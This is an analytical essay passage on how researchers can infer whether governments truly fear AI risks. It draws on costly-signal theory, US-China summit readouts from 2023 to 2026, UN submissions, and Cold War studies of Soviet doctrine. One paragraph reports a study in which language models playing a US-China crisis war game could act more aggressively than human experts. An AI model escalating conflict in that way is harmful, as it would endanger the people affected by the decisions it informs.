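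A government may warn of a danger it doesn't fear, hoping that a rival will slow its AI development or relax its export controls, or that other countries will see it as the responsible power. It may also deny a danger it does fear, because an admission would unsettle investors, help its opponents at home, or show the rival how badly it wants an agreement.

A costly signal is an action that would not be worth its price to a government without the belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 5 if its rival comes to believe that it fears loss of control. A speech about the danger costs 1 whether or not the government has the fear. Either kind of government would give it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Compulsory tests of the strongest models before release would cost 8 in lost growth, but a government with the fear thinks they also prevent harm worth 6, so for that government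 the net cost is only 2. It would impose the tests and come out 3 ahead, while a government without the fear would end up 3 behind and so would not impose them. An action separates the two kinds of government when:

cost with the fear < gain from being believed < cost without the fear

If the rival offers to lift its export controls in return, raising the gain from 5 to 10, a government without the fear will impose the tests too. The tests are then evidence only that the government wants the chips.

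The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between signals that use resources now, such as paying for the tests, and signals that harm the government later if it breaks its word. A public promise at a summit is the second kind. It works best when it is specific enough that someone would notice if the leader broke it, and few promises about AI have been that specific.

### How to compare two readouts

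Governments rarely publish transcripts of summits, so outsiders have to work from each side's readout. A researcher can sort the contents of two readouts like this:

| What the readouts contain | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Both sides report it in similar words | The two sides agreed on it, and officials probably negotiated the wording |
| Only one side reports it | That side wanted it known; the other may not have agreed |
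| One side attributes a statement to the other | What the reporting side wanted the other to have said |
| Neither side reports a topic that everyone expected | No agreement, or an agreement to keep quiet |

It also helps to note who published first, to separate a leader's own words from a staff summary, and to compare each readout with the same government's readout of the previous meeting. Two readouts can differ without either being false, because each side chooses what to report from hours of conversation.

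### California, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the "risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout listed government talks on AI among areas for cooperation, along with a working group on illegal drugs and contacts between the two militaries. In the same readout, Xi named AI and climate change as fields of common interest.

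The American and Chinese governments both reported that they would hold talks, but only the American government said the talks would be about the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks earlier, at a summit in Britain, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, so the omission doesn't show that Chinese officials were unconcerned about those risks. They may have kept the description vague so that they could raise American chip controls at the talks.

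Later events fit that explanation. American and Chinese officials held one session, in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the American side reported raising concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side reported objecting to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They held no second session before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' readouts. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI that about 60 countries endorsed. The matching readouts are good evidence that Xi accepted the Lima statement. It was also an easy promise to make, since neither government was known to want machines to make that decision.

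### Beijing, May 2026

AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 without issuing a joint statement. The Chinese government then announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments, without giving a date. A week after the meeting, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump had mentioned working together on AI safety standards when he spoke to reporters on his plane, and his trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up.

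Beijing had reasons to announce the dialogue whether or not it worried about AI risk. Talks between equals add to China's standing, and Chinese diplomats can argue that a partner in AI safety should not be under chip controls. However, some specialists thought the concern was real. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traced it to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to only a few users. In Lee's account, Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting China's access, but then began to worry that American companies could build such systems, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed.

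If Lee is right, Beijing was mostly concerned about misuse by others and about falling behind. A government with those fears would want talks but would also want its own companies to build similar models quickly. Lee expected China to push for both rules and speed. Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, thought that Mythos had also sharpened worries in both capitals about loss of control.

The announcement proved accurate. In September, China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the four months before that, the evidence showed only that China had announced a dialogue, not that the two countries had agreed on one.

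That first session on AI took place in a round of talks that also covered tariffs, so officials had more reason than usual to say whatever would help the overall deal.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced six public statements on AI in five days.

| Date | Speaker or publisher | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Trump, at the UN | The United States will encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it |
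| 24 September, before the talks | Trump, on social media | Leave it "exactly where it is" |
| 24 September, opening remarks | Xi | AI must always be under human control |
| 24 September, the talks | China's readout | Xi wants to prevent "misuse and abuse"; Trump says AI "concerns the future of humanity" |
| 25 September, late evening | White House fact sheet | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
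| 26 September | Chinese government | The same dialogue and channel |

Stan (2026) notes in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had not published a readout by the morning after the talks. At that point, the only official record of Trump's remarks on AI in the Oval Office was Chinese.

Trump may well have said something like the line in the Chinese readout that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The line mentions no danger, and a president who expects AI to make everyone rich could also say it. In the readout, he then says that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, which is what Beijing had been asking for. Chinese drafters chose these two sentences from about 90 minutes of conversation. Trump's English was also translated into Chinese and back, so the exact words may not be his.

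Xi's remarks in the same readout evidently serve a purpose besides safety. He said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". Officials who wanted fewer export controls would write that sentence whatever they thought of AI.

Trump also claimed to state China's position, but his post is no better as evidence of Chinese policy than the Chinese readout is of American policy. After writing that he wanted to leave the technology alone, he added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press story run by Naharnet, accurately attributed the claim to him. But ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted Xi's opening remarks from the same day, which were about keeping AI under human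 control.

The AI passage in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is nearly identical to the one China's State Council published a day later, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Officials almost certainly negotiated that wording, so it is strong evidence of an agreement, though agreeing to talk commits neither side to much.

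The American and Chinese texts differ in small but informative ways. The American text schedules the next exchange *by* November, while the Chinese text schedules it *in* November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), an English-language announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. Xi may therefore have agreed only that the Americans could use the term.

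Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents could include the theft of a model, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a system escaping its makers' control. The two governments could therefore have agreed on the channel while fearing different things.

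The American and Chinese governments soon described the dialogue differently to other audiences. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI. Presumably Kratsios was reassuring Americans who dislike international regulation, and the spokesman was reassuring countries left out of the dialogue.

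### What had followed by December

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing methods for testing models, as well as a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

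Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He had used nearly the same phrase in September, so the repetition adds little new information. In the readout, Trump says that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence but says nothing about AI. This is weak evidence that he had lost interest in AI, because drafters with room for only a few of his remarks would naturally have chosen the one on Taiwan.

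Trump told the American network NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Eight weeks earlier he had said that the Justice Department was guardrail enough. He may have changed his mind, but on the same day as the NBC remarks he also said that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, and almost any policy would be consistent with both statements.

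Three days before the meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia. The restriction costs American companies sales and risked spoiling the summit, so it is much better evidence of a fear of falling behind than the interview is of a fear of losing control.

By early December, neither government seems to have published a definition of an incident or an account of what its experts discussed in November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

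A real alert through the channel would be credible evidence of concern, because a government that warned its rival about one of its own models would have to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about what the model could do. It would probably do so only if it thought leaving the rival uninformed was more dangerous. Publishing the names of the offices that answer the line would be much easier, but even that would be better evidence than another statement about human control.

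### Replies to the United Nations

Formal submissions avoid some of the problems of readouts. One government writes each submission, has months to do it, and speaks only for itself. When many governments answer the same question, their answers are also easier to compare.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI, other than lethal autonomous weapons, creates for international peace. He published the replies in a report in 2025.

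A state invited to discuss both opportunities and challenges will normally write something about each, so a paragraph on the danger of escalation is weak evidence that anyone in its defence ministry is seriously worried about it. A government's proposal for a rule that would restrict its own forces is stronger evidence.

Russia and North Korea were the only countries to vote against the resolution. Russia still sent a reply, arguing that existing international law is sufficient and that discussion should stay with an expert group in Geneva. Its opposition to new rules is quite credible, because its reply matches its vote and it held to the position when almost no other country did. However, it could oppose new rules either because it thinks the dangers are small or because it wants to avoid restrictions on what it can do.

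China replied in the same general terms as a position paper it had submitted to the Geneva talks in 2021, where it urged countries, especially the major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Chinese military writers generally believe that the United States is ahead, and the country that is behind gains if the leader holds back, so the appeal is poor evidence of Chinese restraint. While Chinese diplomats were making the appeal, PLA units were asking suppliers for AI to find ships, satellites and camouflaged soldiers.

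### A ban that would forbid almost nothing

China's position on autonomous weapons is a clearer case of words that cost little. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said that it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and many people reported this as a breakthrough. The delegation then explained that it meant a ban on using them, not on developing them. Its position paper gave such weapons five characteristics:

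- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets
- they learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected

In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with all these features unacceptable, but accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the ban. China gives up almost nothing by supporting the ban, because an army is unlikely to want a weapon that it can't switch off and that attacks its own side as readily as the enemy, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons.

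China's definition is weak evidence that its officials were worried about loss of control, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. They may have been worried, since the second, third and fifth characteristics describe that danger rather well. The definition's narrow scope can also be defended, because some delegations think it sensible to begin with the weapons that everyone rejects. But the definition would suit at least as well a government that wanted both a reputation for restraint and a free choice of weapons.

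The Geneva expert group works by consensus, which makes such support even easier to give, because a government can endorse a ban knowing that another country will block it.

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, and each country's vote is on record. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The resolution asked only for a report on states' views. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. China may have abstained because it wanted the matter to stay in Geneva, or because it did not badly want a ban, since a government that did would probably have voted yes. The vote is therefore better evidence of China's diplomatic priorities than of its fears.

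Votes also have weaknesses as evidence, because assembly resolutions don't bind anyone and delegations sometimes vote on who wrote a text rather than on its content. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had previously voted yes, voted no, as did Russia. A new American president had taken office between the two votes, and his administration objected to international control of AI in general. The switch is therefore little evidence that the Pentagon had come to think autonomous weapons safer.

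### Putin's sentence

Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world is probably the most quoted statement about AI by any leader. He made it on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. He was speaking to schoolchildren, some in the hall and others watching from schools elsewhere in Russia, and the lesson was meant to interest them in science and their country's future.

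Putin first called AI the future of all humankind, with enormous opportunities and threats that are hard to predict. He then made the famous remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that it would be very undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology.

The full passage is less menacing than the sentence alone, though the promise to share was at least as easy to make as the rest. A president might have told children this because he was planning a national drive for AI, or only because he wanted more of them to study mathematics. In either case, he would not have chosen that audience to announce a defence policy.

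The remark reached the rest of the world mostly as a headline. Three days later Elon Musk responded on Twitter, warning that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Analysts then opened reports on the AI race with the sentence, and the Congressional Research Service quoted it as a sign of Russia's intentions. Few of those who repeated it mentioned the children or the warning against monopoly. These quotations all come from one event, so a researcher who finds the sentence in 50 reports still has only one piece of evidence.

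Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin approved by decree in October 2019, is a much better guide to its policy than his remark about ruling the world. The strategy does seek leading positions for Russia in AI, but most of it concerns research, data, training and economic growth, and very little concerns war. Putin returned to the subject of monopoly in November 2023, when he called Western dominance of AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. That worry recurs in his later statements and fits Russian spending on domestic models, so it is a safer summary of Russian thinking than the earlier remark.

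President Trump spoke in similar terms in September 2026, a few weeks before the fact sheet on the dialogue with China. ABC News reported that he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He was playing down the need to slow AI development, and anyone quoting the line years from now will need to include that context.

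## Checking readings against archives, interviews and surveys

Nobody can yet check most readings of official texts on AI against what the officials privately thought, because the internal records are closed and many of the officials are still in office. The best available test comes from a Cold War dispute over whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. American analysts read Soviet military writings to find out, and as the Soviet Union was collapsing, some of its former policymakers agreed to answer questions.

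### Two readings of Soviet doctrine

In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts examine the secret data behind the government's regular estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the team acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks to read the material and write the report.

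Team B's main complaint was that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard" data, such as satellite images of missile silos, and then guessed at motives by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error it called "mirror-imaging". Team B gave more weight to "soft" data, meaning what Soviet leaders and officers said and wrote about strategy. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of arms and seemed to believe "nuclear war could be fought and won".

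Pipes repeated the argument in public in a 1977 article for *Commentary*, drawing on Soviet military books. In a talk that October, he predicted that the Soviets would lead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982 (Gadecki 1977, *U.S. Defense*).

Raymond Garthoff, a scholar and diplomat who had taken part in the arms control talks of the late 1960s and early 1970s, read the Soviet evidence differently. He used the General Staff's restricted journal, *Military Thought*, as well as open publications and his conversations with Soviet diplomats. He concluded that the political leadership had stopped seeking superiority and considered mutual deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other, basically stable.

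Soviet leaders' public statements supported Garthoff's reading but could not settle the dispute. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* recounts that Leonid Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and in 1982 promised the United Nations that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. A government that expected to win a nuclear war would also have had good reason to say these things.

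Other Americans' agreement with Team B couldn't settle whether its reading was right. In an interview kept by the broadcaster WGBH, a member of the team pointed out that a panel appointed under President Carter had reached very similar conclusions, but the panel may only have read the same texts in the same way. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised Team B for representing one segment of opinion and for spending much of its effort on old estimates.

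### What the Soviet witnesses said

John Hines, an American army officer and Soviet specialist who had worked among the Pentagon's analysts, interviewed former Soviet officials between 1990 and 1994. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) presents the results for the Pentagon office that sponsored the study. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), contains interview records for 22 people on the Soviet side, including a former chief of the General Staff, missile specialists, military modellers and members of the Party department that oversaw the arms industry. Hines also interviewed seven Americans, including two former defence secretaries.

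| Question | Team B | Garthoff | Soviet witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Soviet leaders seek superiority? | Yes | No, they had given it up | Yes, even after reaching parity |
| Did they accept mutual vulnerability? | No | Yes, as the basis of a stable balance | They knew it existed but thought it neither desirable nor stable |
| Did they expect to win a nuclear war? | Yes | They hoped to come out less damaged | No, though doctrine said victory was possible |
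| What drove the build-up? | Soviet ambition and doctrine | Largely American weapons programmes | Competition with America, and above all the arms factories |

Team B was therefore right about superiority but wrong in its most alarming claim, that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. According to Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the leading missile research institute, his staff told the defence minister in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. General Andriian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the General Staff, described a 1972 exercise in which a simulated American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev had to press a button to order the simulated reply, his hand trembled and he asked repeatedly whether it was definitely an exercise.

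Hardly any Americans had understood how much power the Soviet arms factories had. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Party's defence industry department, recalled a plant director who asked Dmitrii Ustinov, then defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them. The director asked how else he would feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles.

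A government's purchases are therefore not always better evidence of its beliefs than its words. American analysts inferred from the extra missiles a plan to fight a long war, but the missiles were better evidence of the factories' influence. Anyone who infers a government's beliefs from large purchases of AI should likewise ask how hard the suppliers pushed to sell it.

Soviet analysts misread the United States too. American officials repeatedly said that their strategy was deterrence, yet virtually all the witnesses had believed that Washington was preparing to strike first. One reason was that American missile silos looked poorly protected in satellite photographs, and Soviet planners reasoned that a country expecting to be hit first would have protected them better.

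Hines thought that senior American officials had judged Soviet aims more accurately than their analysts had, because the officials looked at the data themselves and often ignored the analysts' interpretation. This may be true, but he interviewed the officials in the last three months of 1991, when the Soviet Union was about to dissolve, and they may have remembered their earlier judgments as more accurate than they were.

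### Why the texts misled

Soviet officers could not easily publish the view that nobody would win a nuclear war. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for military intelligence, explained that ideology required the official belief in victory. Danilevich said that the results of the 1972 study never circulated, and that later models used assumptions that made the destruction look smaller. An officer would have written much the same optimistic passage whether he believed it or not, so the passage is little evidence of what he believed (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

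What officers published could also differ from what they taught in secret. In 1966 the same general edited two textbooks on tactics. The open one dealt mainly with nuclear war, while the secret one was entirely about fighting with conventional weapons under the threat of nuclear attack. According to Hines, the military did not openly publish the secret book's preference for conventional war until 1982, so a foreigner who relied on the open textbook would have been misled for 16 years.

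American analysts also made mistakes. Some quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were current doctrine in the 1980s. Some translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", which made any Soviet discussion of war sound like a plan to wage one. They also compared writers from different professions. The Soviet Union looked more warlike partly because its writing on war came from generals, while the best-known American writing on nuclear strategy came from political scientists and lawyers who discussed how to prevent war.

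The same mismatch could easily occur with AI. Comparing articles by Chinese officers with papers from American civilian institutes would probably make China look more interested in combat and less in safety, even if the two governments held identical views.

Hines's most serious charge was that analysts read into Soviet doctrine the policy they wanted for the United States, whether that was preparing to fight a nuclear war or pure deterrence. One senior strategist admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had influenced his own and others' descriptions of the Soviets. In effect, Hines accused Team B's side of the same mirror-imaging that it had found in the agencies.

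Hines was not neutral, since he had lost bureaucratic fights with the people he was criticising. Team B also still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and argues that the habit still harms American assessments. Both could be right, because Team B's warning against mirror-imaging could be sound even if Team B then ignored it.

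### How far to trust the witnesses

Retired officials forget things and like to make their past decisions look sensible. Hines tried to reduce the resulting errors by asking people the same questions, interviewing them separately where he could, and returning to them over months or years. He compared their answers with issues of *Military Thought* and with lectures from the General Staff academy that an Afghan colonel had copied in the 1970s. Some witnesses disliked tape recorders, so parts of the record are only notes or summaries that he wrote afterwards.

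The witnesses agreed on the main points more often than on details. Kataev and another witness said that "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles automatically if the leadership had been killed, was in service. A third said he had helped design it but that the military rejected it, and Danilevich said that work on it had stopped. Their recollections of what other people believed deserve some caution, since these four insiders disagreed even about whether the system existed.

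The post an official held also affected his answers. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was still advising President Gorbachev when Hines spoke to him in 1991, said that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first, and that a pre-emptive strike had not been technically possible until very recently. Danilevich, however, said that pre-emption had been the doctrine throughout the 1960s. Akhromeev may have been thinking of an unprovoked attack, but his answer was also the official Soviet position.

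Danilevich supplied about a third of the interview record, so the study depends heavily on one well-informed man. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the study's sponsor, Andrew Marshall, was not persuaded by the claims about the arms industry. Generals had an obvious motive to blame industrialists for the waste, but men from the industry's side, including Kataev, said much the same, which makes the claims more credible.

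Documents would have been a better check, but Hines tried repeatedly to get into the Party and defence ministry archives and failed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, later used Soviet documents and found that American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the protection of their silos. This weakened the case that Moscow was building a force to fight and win a war. But some of those documents came from Kataev's papers, so they are not fully independent of the interviews.

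### What leaders and agencies look at

Readers of doctrine tend to assume that governments also judge each other by doctrine. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this by using archival records to trace which evidence people cited when they explained what they thought the adversary wanted. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration and by the Reagan administration in his second term.

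Leaders relied mostly on their existing theories and on vivid personal impressions, particularly from meeting the other side's leader. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to count. Yarhi-Milo found much less support for the idea that either group worked mainly from the adversary's doctrine. Costly signals didn't automatically change leaders' minds, because leaders tended to notice the ones that fitted what they already believed.

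Ronald Reagan's trust in Mikhail Gorbachev grew through their summits. His impression proved a better guide than the assessments of American intelligence agencies, which kept counting Soviet weapons and were slower to see that Soviet aims had changed. Neville Chamberlain also trusted his impressions, and after meeting Hitler in 1938 he wrongly believed that Hitler would keep his word. Yarhi-Milo's evidence explains how people reach such judgements, but it does not provide a rule for telling which are correct.

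If leaders still work this way, Trump's opinion of China's intentions on AI may come more from his conversations with Xi than from any Chinese plan, and the agencies may be judging those intentions by counting chips and data centres. A researcher who reconstructs the American view of China from documents that Americans could have read may therefore describe reasoning that never took place.

### Asking officials about AI

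Researchers who study how states reason about AI risk can question a state's officials without waiting for the state to collapse. But few have done so systematically, and most of their respondents had little influence over national policy.

In one of the better surveys, published in 2025, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with some benefits, and many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. Support for regulation rose between the two rounds, a change that a single survey would have missed. But local officials have no say in how the Pentagon tests its models, and most local governments had no published AI policy to compare with the answers.

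Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed senior officers at US war colleges and published results in late 2023 and early 2024. He described AI systems that differed in purpose and in how closely people supervised them, then asked the officers how much they trusted each system and whether they supported using it. Human oversight generally raised their trust. Some officers supported using systems they did not much trust.

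The officers' preference for oversight matches the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they knew what the directive said, so the match is weak evidence that they agreed with it. Their willingness to use systems they distrusted is more informative, because the department's published strategies usually present trust as something to establish before deployment. That willingness also resembles the argument in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum that delay was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Asking officers the same questions now would help show whether the memorandum changed their views or expressed what many already thought.

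War games put people in a situation and record what they do, which can reveal priorities that they wouldn't state in a survey. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same crisis. The people and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. These differences are a good reason for researchers who can't get access to Chinese officers not to treat a language model's imitation of them as evidence.

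In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The people who ran the sessions reported that races between the players were destabilising, and that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep. The players came from many professions, so the results can't be attributed to officials. The designers had also decided in advance how dangerous advanced AI would be, so players may have responded sensibly to the game's rules without believing that the world works that way.

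No one seems to have published a survey that includes comparable questions about loss of control and covers a representative sample of serving Chinese officers. Foreigners meet Chinese experts at unofficial dialogues, but the Chinese side usually has a say in who attends. The experts know that colleagues may hear about their answers, and some may attend to pass on a message.

### Access, rank and guarded answers

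Low response rates can make a survey of officials almost worthless, even when the sample looks large. Suppose a ministry lets researchers write to 1,000 officials, 200 reply, and 120 of those (60%) fear loss of control. Depending on the views of the 800 who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. Officials who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share is likely to be below 60%, but the survey alone can't show how far below.

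A representative sample may still miss the people who shape policy. In the Soviet case, one adviser on doctrine was far more informative than a hundred regimental commanders, because the commanders would have repeated their training. Researchers who study AI policy need to reach the few people who draft the directives, who are usually the least free to talk. It is therefore useful to record each respondent's post and access as well as rank, much as researchers do for people who write Chinese articles.

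Officials may be more candid if nobody can tell what an individual answered. In one method, each official flips a coin in private, answers "yes" after heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly after tails. If the share of "yes" answers is *y*, the estimated share who really hold the view is:

true share = 2*y* − 1

If 60% answer "yes", about 20% hold the view. A "yes" can't embarrass an official, because it may only mean that the coin landed heads. The estimate is less precise because about half of the answers contain no information. The method works only if officials trust the researchers and follow the instructions. An official who fears that the ministry is watching may answer "no" even after heads.

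### What carries over from the Soviet case

The practical lessons from reading Soviet doctrine apply fairly directly to documents about AI. Officers may have to write in favour of a doctrine they privately doubt, a published text may differ from the one used to train officers, and a quotation may be out of date. Quotations about AI date sooner, because AI is changing much faster than Soviet nuclear doctrine did. There is also still a danger that people will use another country's documents to argue about their own. Americans who want a national AGI programme have a reason to find one in China, and those who want a pause have a reason to find Chinese officials who would agree to it.

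Other parts of the Soviet case fit AI less well. By the 1970s Soviet planners had lived with nuclear weapons for more than 20 years and could use tests and models to estimate the effects of a war. Officials who write about loss of control over AI are describing something that has not yet happened on a large scale, and many may not have a settled belief for an interviewer to discover. The Soviet state also owned the manufacturers that pressed it to buy missiles, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems. Their executives may know far more about the risks than the ministers whose documents researchers read.

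Alarming readings of a rival can also be right. Team B correctly judged that the Soviet Union wanted superiority, which Garthoff, who was more reassuring, got wrong. One dispute is too small a sample to show how often readings of official texts are wrong.

Hines could check the two readings only because the Soviet system was ending and its officials had become willing to talk. Akhromeev killed himself six months after their second interview, and three others who had agreed to talk, including another former chief of the General Staff, died before Hines could question them. Researchers could interview officials working on AI today and promise to seal the transcripts for 10 or 20 years. The officials might then speak more freely, and they would not have to recall events from decades earlier.

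## Whether a government has a single view

Even candid interviews with every relevant official might not show what "the government" believed, because the officials might disagree. The four Soviet insiders who contradicted each other about the "Dead Hand" launch system had all served the same state. Researchers who write "Moscow believed" or "Beijing fears" write as if such people shared one view. This shorthand is often harmless, but it can make a text look like evidence of a belief that nobody in the government holds.

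### Three explanations of the same act

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) described three ways to explain what a state does and applied each to the events of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade.

In the rational-actor model, a state has one set of goals, compares its options and picks the one with the best expected results. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. On this account, the United States chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, and because it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

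In the organisational model, a state is a loose collection of large bodies that mostly repeat what they have done before. Leaders can choose only among the routines that these bodies have ready. Kennedy's advisers wanted to hear about a small, "surgical" air strike, but the air force offered an adapted version of an existing plan to bomb targets all over Cuba, with some 500 sorties. One reason was that its manuals classed the missiles as mobile. The Soviet crews would have needed about six days to move them, but Kennedy had chosen the blockade by the time anyone established this.

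In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs, loyalties and amounts of power push for different policies, and the result may be something that none of them wanted. The model's adherents say that an official's position on an issue depends on the post he holds.

Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game watched on a screen that doesn't show who moves the pieces. Most viewers would assume that each side had one player with a plan, as in the rational-actor model. The moves could also come from several organisations that each move their own pieces by habit, or from a committee that bargains over every move. Allison thought the rational-actor model was useful and wanted the other two models to supplement it.

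### One sentence in a strategy

Suppose a defence ministry publishes an AI strategy that says, "By 2030 commanders at every level will use AI decision aids, and a human operator will be able to override them at any time."

| Model | How the override clause got there | What a reader should expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The ministry weighed speed against loss of control and decided that the safeguard was worth its cost | Money for override systems; a weaker clause if a rival pulls ahead and the delay becomes more costly |
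| Organisational | The drafters took it from an older directive on autonomous weapons, and 2030 is when the current equipment plan ends | Nearly the same sentence in the next strategy, and existing checklists applied to the new software |
| Bargaining | The army wanted the decision aids by 2028, the lawyers wanted human approval of every order, and they settled on this | A new fight when somebody has to pay, and a different clause if the chief lawyer leaves |

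The clause is good evidence that the ministry fears loss of control only on the rational-actor reading. On the organisational reading, it is evidence of what somebody feared when the older directive was written, possibly before anyone had built a large language model. On the bargaining reading, the lawyers may be more worried about courts than about loss of control.

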